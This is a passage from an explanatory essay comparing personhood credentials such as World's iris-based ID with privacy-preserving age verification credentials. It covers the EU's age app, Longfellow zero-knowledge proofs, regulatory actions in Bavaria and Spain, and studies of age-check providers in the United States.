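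Letting people delete their codes conflicts with limiting each person to one credential. The Foundation told the regulator that basing the system on consent would defeat its purpose, and that allowing users to cancel their World ID and have their codes erased had already come at a significant cost. If Alice could erase her code and enrol again with a new secret, sites would treat her as a new person, even if the issuer had cancelled her first credential. The system would then limit her to one credential at a time rather than one ever. A forum could tolerate that, and deletion lets people leave a system they no longer trust. Vote organisers could accept only credentials issued before the vote began.

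The order's penalties are modest: €50,000 for each of the eight main obligations and €5,000 for each of the eight reporting duties. Ignoring all of them would cost €440,000, although the regulator kept the right to impose fines as well. DL News reported that World had appealed and that a Bavarian court would review the findings. The appeal postponed the deadlines, which start only when the decision becomes final.

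Spain's data protection agency suspended World's activity there without waiting for Bavaria's regulator. It used Article 66.1 of the EU's data protection law, which allows a national regulator to act urgently on its own territory, and the National Court upheld the suspension, according to the law firm Letslaw. By then World had scanned about 400,000 people in Spain. World took the agency to court and accused it of not complying with EU law, Biometric Update reported. In June 2024 World committed to keeping its activity suspended.

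On 23 January 2026, Tools for Humanity wrote to Spain's data protection agency about changes to the company's operations (AEPD, 2026). The agency replied on 13 February with a formal warning that the planned processing could break the law. PPC Land notes that this was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law. World had been about to reopen in Barcelona, but three days after the warning the agency announced a postponement (MLex, *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says*, 2026).

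World gives people cryptocurrency after they enrol, which troubles regulators. World calls the scheme voluntary, but consent is weaker from someone who needs the money for food than from someone who is merely curious, and the same sum attracts more people in poorer places. Buterin defends regular payments on security grounds. They give people a reason to learn what the credential is, and they give anyone who has sold a credential a reason to enrol again and cancel the one they sold. His argument supports a small regular payment better than a large sum on the day of the scan.

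Children are the subject of a separate inquiry. BayLDA's president, Michael Will, told DL News that many parents, especially in Portugal and Spain, were asking for erasure. World declined to comment on the inquiry, and says it no longer has the codes and can't retrieve one for a particular person. If so, the design that protects a child's privacy also prevents a parent from requesting the child's record by name. A new scan could show whether a match exists, but the system would need another step to find and delete the matching shares. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that World was tightening its age restrictions. This is the better remedy because it keeps children out of the system.

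### A state as issuer

Regulators could stop World from scanning because it is a company. A government that issues credentials answers mainly to its own courts and voters, so much depends on how independent they are. A democratic state has advantages over a company because it already has a register, and citizens it refuses may have a right of appeal that a company's terms don't offer. But it can also punish people for what they say, and it controls the border.

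Buterin lists ways a government could turn even a private system against its citizens. It could ban independent Orbs or force people to enrol with a key that officials control. It could also hide scanners in passport booths and register travellers without their knowledge. Requiring each applicant to say a set phrase aloud would make secret enrolment harder but would not stop open coercion.

The rules for China's state system for proving identity online took effect on 15 July 2025. Adler and colleagues mention the system as a 2024 proposal to tie online activity to legal identities, which privacy advocates criticised. A person enrols with an identity document and receives a "network number" (a string of letters and digits) and a matching certificate, which they can present to websites instead of their name and identity number. Enrolment is formally voluntary, but many Chinese services already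 have to establish their users' real identities, so users are mostly choosing who holds their details.

The scheme can reduce what companies learn, a real benefit in a country where they have had to collect identity numbers. But it lacks the second property of a personhood credential, that the issuer can't trace its use. The state runs the service that confirms each number, so it could learn which sites a person uses and cut her off from many at once. A European wallet with unlinkable proofs would hide those sites from the issuing state, but that state could still withdraw the identification data the proofs depend on.

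Short-lived tokens delay the withdrawal of a person's credentials. Suppose Alice collects a month's supply of blind-signed tokens on the first of the month, and the government orders the issuer to cut her off on the second. The issuer can't cancel her tokens individually because it never saw them. It could change its key early, but that would cancel everyone else's tokens too and make the intervention obvious. Alice therefore has about four weeks to appeal, warn others or find another issuer.

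Once Alice's monthly tokens run out, the issuer can leave her with none by refusing her next refill. A credential that lasts ten years gives a government fewer chances to refuse renewal, but the issuer then needs a way to cancel lost and stolen credentials, and it can use the same method against a dissident. The issuer doesn't need a way to cancel monthly tokens, but Alice has to ask its permission twelve times a year.

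## How do age credentials compare with personhood credentials?

The EU is already building an age verification app that will let Alice prove to a website that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth. She will have to go back to an issuer at least every three months to renew her proofs. These proofs are much like personhood credentials, but a website can't use them to tell how many different people are behind its accounts.

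### Why an age credential needs no count

A wine shop learns nothing new if Alice proves thirty times that she is over 18, but a council that receives thirty proofs of personhood needs to know whether they came from thirty different people. Porcelli writes that without a limit, one person could vouch for any number of clients, which would make the proof worthless. This is right for any site that counts votes or accounts, but slightly overstated in general, because even an unlimited proof shows that a human once enrolled.

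Enrolment is much easier for age credentials than for personhood credentials because nobody is harmed if one person holds several. If Alice has two nationalities, she can get an age credential from each country. The issuer doesn't have to compare her with everyone already enrolled, so it needs no iris codes and can't wrongly refuse her as a duplicate. An age credential also works better without a nullifier, the code that exposes repeat use, because a nullifier would let an adult site recognise Alice whenever she came back.

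People have less reason to refuse to lend an age proof than a personhood credential. Someone who rents out a personhood credential that allows one vote gives up their own vote, but an adult who lends an age proof gives up nothing, because they are still over 18 afterwards. The harm from a lent age proof falls mainly on the child who gets into the site, while a thousand rented personhood credentials can change the result of a vote for everyone who took part honestly.

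### Does an age proof show that someone is human?

An age credential is some evidence that a human is involved, because the issuer should have checked a real person's documents. It also offers a little evidence of presence if the app requires a PIN or fingerprint each time, although anyone who knows the PIN can enter it. It offers no evidence of uniqueness.

If the vaping consultation had accepted only responses with a zero-knowledge proof of age, one adult could have sent all 90,835 flagged responses. At one second per proof, a phone would need about 25 hours. The official app asks for approval each time, which would take about 250 hours at ten seconds per approval, but a modified app might skip that step. If a campaign paid one adult $12, the low offer on RentAHuman for creating an account, the credential would cost about a hundredth of a cent per response. Paid CAPTCHA solvers charge up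 to half a cent per CAPTCHA.

The EU system also has a less private mode, which uses up one signed proof per visit. The app receives these proofs in batches of about 30, so the campaign would need 3,028 batches. If the issuer allowed each person one batch a week, one adult would need 58 years to collect them. The mode that better protects Alice's privacy therefore does less to stop one person from posing as many.

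A missing age proof is even weaker evidence of whether a user is human, because a 15-year-old is human but can't prove that she is over 18. If a fifth of a country's population is under 18, a site that used age proofs to test for humans would wrongly refuse at least 20% of people there.

### The EU system step by step

The European Commission's *Threat Model* describes how the system works and which attacks its designers considered. To buy wine online, Alice would go through five steps:

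1. She installs the app, or uses the same function in her national wallet, and proves her age to an issuer. She can use a national electronic ID, or scan the chip in her passport and let software compare her face with the passport photo. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* adds two other routes, a service counter and an app such as her bank's that already has her date of birth.
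2. The issuer checks that the app is genuine and sends it a batch of signed proofs. Each states only that the holder is over 18. The specification recommends a validity of at most three months, and the dates on all the proofs in a batch follow a common pattern so that they can't identify her.
3. The wine shop requests a proof and sends a random number that is good for this visit only. The app shows Alice which site is asking, and she approves with her PIN or fingerprint.
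4. The app sends a zero-knowledge proof if her phone can make one. Otherwise it sends one of the signed proofs and deletes its copy.
5. The shop checks the answer against an EU list of trusted issuers. It never contacts the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn where she shops.

A shop doesn't have to register with anyone before asking for proof of age. A fraudulent site can therefore ask too, but it receives only the answer "over 18".

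The two modes in the fourth step, signed proofs and zero-knowledge proofs, differ in how well they protect Alice from her issuer. With a signed proof, as with the EU wallets' single-use credentials, an issuer that keeps copies can compare records with a site and identify her. With a zero-knowledge proof, the issuer and the site have no records they can match. A signed proof also shows which issuer vouched for her, which usually reveals her country.

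This difference led to a dispute about whether the private mode was optional. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that the specification said only that apps "should" support zero-knowledge proofs. According to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, the European Commission made them the mandatory method in August 2026, with signed proofs as a fallback. Sites must accept both because some phones can't produce zero-knowledge proofs, and the objection still has some force for those phones. In April, Biometric Update reported that zero-knowledge proofs were ready on Android but not on iPhones, whose owners would get batches of single-use proofs for the time being.

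### How Longfellow hides an ordinary document

The zero-knowledge proofs come from Longfellow, a system by the cryptographers Frigo and shelat. It works with a "mobile document", or mdoc, the format used for digital driving licences. The issuer makes an mdoc by hashing each attribute, such as "over 18: true", together with a random number. It then lists the hashes with the validity dates and a public key belonging to the holder's phone, and signs the list with ECDSA.

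When Alice shows the document in the plain way, the site makes four checks:

- The issuer's signature on the list is valid.
- "Over 18: true" matches one of the hashes.
- The document has not expired.
- The phone has signed the site's random number with the key named in the list.

The signature, the hashes and the phone's key are the same every time a holder shows the same copy of her credential, so two sites could use any of them to recognise her.

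With Longfellow, Alice's phone runs the checks itself. It sends the site "over 18: true" and a proof that every check succeeded, but not the signature, the hash list or the phone's key. The checks are written as a circuit, a fixed sequence of small calculations. Before accepting the proof, the site must confirm that the circuit is on an official list, because an altered circuit could leave out a check.

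Many earlier anonymous credentials needed special signatures, so every issuer would have had to change how it signs. Longfellow proves that an ordinary ECDSA signature is valid, so issuers can keep signing as they do now. This requires more computation on the phone, but Porcelli puts the time at under a second. Having to disclose at least one attribute is a drawback for proving personhood, but it is harmless in an age check because the site has asked for one.

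A proof can be correct even when the enrolment behind it was wrong. If an issuer gives an adult's credential to a 14-year-old, Longfellow will still prove that the credential is genuine. Celi makes the related point in *When ZKPs aren't enough and what it means for age verification policy* that designers have to examine the whole architecture, not just the proof.

The cryptography is sounder than some critics suggest. Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* quotes an EU annex that called the scheme a "private, beta implementation" without peer review. The Commission now cites a peer-reviewed paper from 2026 and three outside reviews from 2025, and the developers have since fixed the problems those reviews found. But the Commission rates the remaining risk of forged proofs as "none", reasoning that a forger would have to steal an issuer's key or break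 well-studied cryptography. That rating needs another look because Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in algorithms they did not name.

### How far the roll-out has gone

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) asks every member state to submit a plan by 30 June and offer the system by 31 December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification* describes the recommendation as non-binding, so a state that misses a deadline breaks no law. The Commission began a pilot in July 2025 and called the app technically ready in April 2026. Its Blueprint lists seven countries piloting the system in their national wallets during 2026: France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland.

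The published app, though "technically ready", is a reference version and not a finished service, according to the Commission's own threat model. Each country has to supply the missing parts, including the service that compares faces and the check that a passport is authentic. The Commission was also still working out the rules for admitting issuers and apps to its trusted lists.

Of the parts that outsiders have criticised, enrolment is the weakest. Yivi, which makes a competing wallet, objects that the issuer trusts a date of birth reported by the user's own phone. The Commission still concedes the point, warning that a phone's owner can manipulate a passport check that runs only on that phone, leaving the issuer with no independent evidence that the check took place. It tells countries to add a check on a server or use a national electronic ID instead. A country that did neither would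 be issuing untraceable proofs of age without having verified the age.

The Commission accepts credential lending as a medium risk. The default version of the app checks that the phone is near the browser, so a stranger in another city can't approve a teenager's visit. An adult in the same room still can, and an adult can also enrol on the teenager's phone, which then works without the adult for up to three months. To deter people from doing this for money, each enrolment serves only one genuine phone, and issuers are supposed to limit how many batches of credentials each person gets.

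A face scan at every use would stop most of this, but the Commission rejected it as a disproportionate invasion of privacy for a yes-or-no question, which seems right for buying a bottle of wine. The system doesn't require a way to cancel individual proofs, so a thief with a stolen issuer key might be able to forge them for up to three months. The Commission also accepts this risk, because an age proof isn't used to establish identity, move money or sign a contract.

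### Age checks in use today

Most adult sites that check age still send visitors to a company that inspects a document, a payment card or a face, rather than using anything like the EU system. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) predicts that using such third parties will be by far the most common arrangement, because it is hard for a site to build its own age checks.

In *Papers, Please* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues measured how common these companies are in the United States. They listed more than 60 providers and wrote software to detect their code on web pages. In August 2025 they loaded the home pages of a million popular sites as if from Texas and Georgia, which required age checks for sites with enough sexual material, and from New York, which did not. Among the roughly 780,000 sites that loaded from all three states, they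 found a provider on 1,650 in Georgia, 1,602 in Texas and 619 in New York.

One British company, Yoti, served over 60% of the sites with a provider in Texas and Georgia, but its customer base is narrower than that share suggests. Of its 991 sites in Georgia, 701 appear to belong to one operator of adult sites and 214 to another. Without those two operators, Yoti's share of the remaining sites falls to about 10%. The concentration still matters to visitors because one company handles the checks for all 991 sites.

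In Georgia, the software detected an age check on only 13.8% of the sites that label themselves as adult, and in Texas on 14.2%. These figures are too low. The researchers inspected 200 such sites by hand and found that the software had missed 16 of the 48 that used a provider. Correcting for this raises the share to about a fifth, so teenagers can still reach many adult sites without an age check.

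Minocha and colleagues then examined the code that Yoti runs in the visitor's browser. Depending on the method, a visitor may have to hand over a photo of her face, a government ID or her card details. Yoti also collects technical details about her browser and device that could help to recognise her later. Some of the information goes to other companies she may never have heard of, such as card processors and document validators. In one case, the card processor Stripe learned which site she was trying to visit. The researchers' summary, Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, reports that Yoti said it had fixed this, but that they had not confirmed the fix. They also found that a motivated attacker could get past the check.

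These findings are relevant to the US Supreme Court's 2025 decision to uphold the Texas law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that sites and verification companies have "every incentive to assure users of their privacy". But companies could reassure users without collecting less data about them. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 states have active age verification laws, and 18 of them forbid companies to retain personal information after the check. Tennessee instead requires providers to keep at least seven years of "anonymized" verification data.

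A rule about deletion helps only if everyone who handles the documents follows it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had broken into a customer service provider's systems and might have seen ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the provider had been using to review appeals about age. *Age Verification Architecture* (Knodel, Scalone and colleagues, 2026) warns that widespread credential checks create large stores of data for intruders to attack. The EU design reduces this danger because sites never receive a document, but its issuers still handle passports at enrolment.

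Estimating age from a face requires no documents but makes more mistakes. When NIST tested six such programs in 2024, the best was off by an average of 3.1 years on a set of visa photos, and errors were almost always larger for women. If the errors follow a bell curve around the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years. A site that admitted everyone with an estimated age of at least 18 would then let in about 40% of people who had just turned 17 and refuse 30% of those who had just turned 20. If the site raised the threshold to 25, only 2% of the 17-year-olds would get in, but 78% of 22-year-olds would have to prove their age some other way.

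Evidence from outside the United States is no more reassuring about current age checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined 154 popular adult sites in Britain, France, Germany and Italy by hand and concluded that their checks were closer to compliance than to protection. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social networks since December 2025, and in January 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. But one child may have had several accounts, and some children may have opened new ones under a false age. Because age checks don't count people, they can't show how many children stayed off the platforms.

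### The two credentials side by side

The table compares the EU's age credential with personhood credentials as Adler and colleagues define them, but its row on legal backing covers age checks in general.

| | Age credential | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The holder is over a given age | The issuer enrolled a human, and only once |
| Root of trust | An electronic ID, a passport or another record of birth date | A state register, a body scan, a gathering or acquaintances |
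| Need for uniqueness | None | Essential for votes and limits per person |
| Harm from lending | Falls mainly on the child admitted, and the lender loses nothing | Falls on everyone else in the vote or forum, and the lender may lose a turn |
| What the issuer learns | Identity or birth date at enrolment, but not the sites visited | Whatever enrolment requires, but not the sites visited |
| What the site learns | "Over 18", and usually the country in the fallback mode | A pseudonym that lets it recognise the holder on that site |
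| Who is refused | Everyone under the age limit, and adults without suitable documents or phones | People the issuer can't enrol, and those it mistakes for duplicates |
| Legal backing | Laws in 25 US states, Britain and Australia, and an EU recommendation | No comparable requirement to use one |
| Deployment | Pilots in seven EU countries | 18 million people verified by World, and much smaller projects |

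### Could age checks turn into personhood checks?

Governments are pushing age credentials, so these may reach most people before personhood credentials do. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on top of existing ones such as digital driving licences. Porcelli treats the EU age system as a template, arguing that it establishes that the EU accepts anonymous proofs derived from a wallet and doesn't require sites that check only such proofs to register. A personhood system could reuse the trusted list, the secure keys on people's phones and the browser feature that requests a credential, and a proof that someone is "over 0" would already prove that they are human.

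Alice could use an app she already had to show the council that she is human, and nobody would have to scan her irises. Using the app would also be far more private than sending an ID to a verification company.

The age system would not ensure that each person is counted only once, though, which is the harder part. The Recommendation allows both public and private issuers, and Alice may enrol with several because no one has a reason to stop her. Counting her once would require the issuers to recognise her as the same person and her wallet to keep her from replacing one pseudonym with another, and countries could complete the age system without doing either.

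The danger is that age checks will spread to sites that don't need them. Georgia Tech's researchers warn that sites may verify everyone to avoid legal risk, that age checks may end up deciding who can speak online, and that a government could then shut people out by invalidating their IDs. Their evidence of spread is that they detected verification providers on sites in New York, which had no age-check law. This evidence is fairly thin, because only 39 of the New York detections were on sites that label themselves as adult, and the most common provider there was ID.me, which the researchers suspect was verifying identity for other reasons. A better reason to worry is that age laws have extended from pornography to social media, in Mississippi and Australia for example.

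An age app could also change without its users noticing. Alice's zero-knowledge proofs now keep the epilepsy forum from telling whether she has visited before. If an update added a nullifier, she would have one fixed pseudonym there and could no longer open a second account, a loss that troubles Buterin. The Recommendation offers some protection, since it says platforms should process only the age information they strictly need and that age checks should not give them new ways to track people. But it isn't binding, and a later law could permit what it discourages. Legislators could require a separate credential for counting people, so that someone who installed an app to buy wine would have to agree before it gave her a permanent pseudonym.

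A government that reused the app for voting would also have to reconsider the risks that the Commission accepted because the stakes were low. Someone who stole an issuer's key could let teenagers into adult sites until the forged proofs stopped working. In a system that counted people, the thief could create credentials for thousands of nonexistent voters, and a three-month limit on those credentials would not help if the vote took place before they expired.
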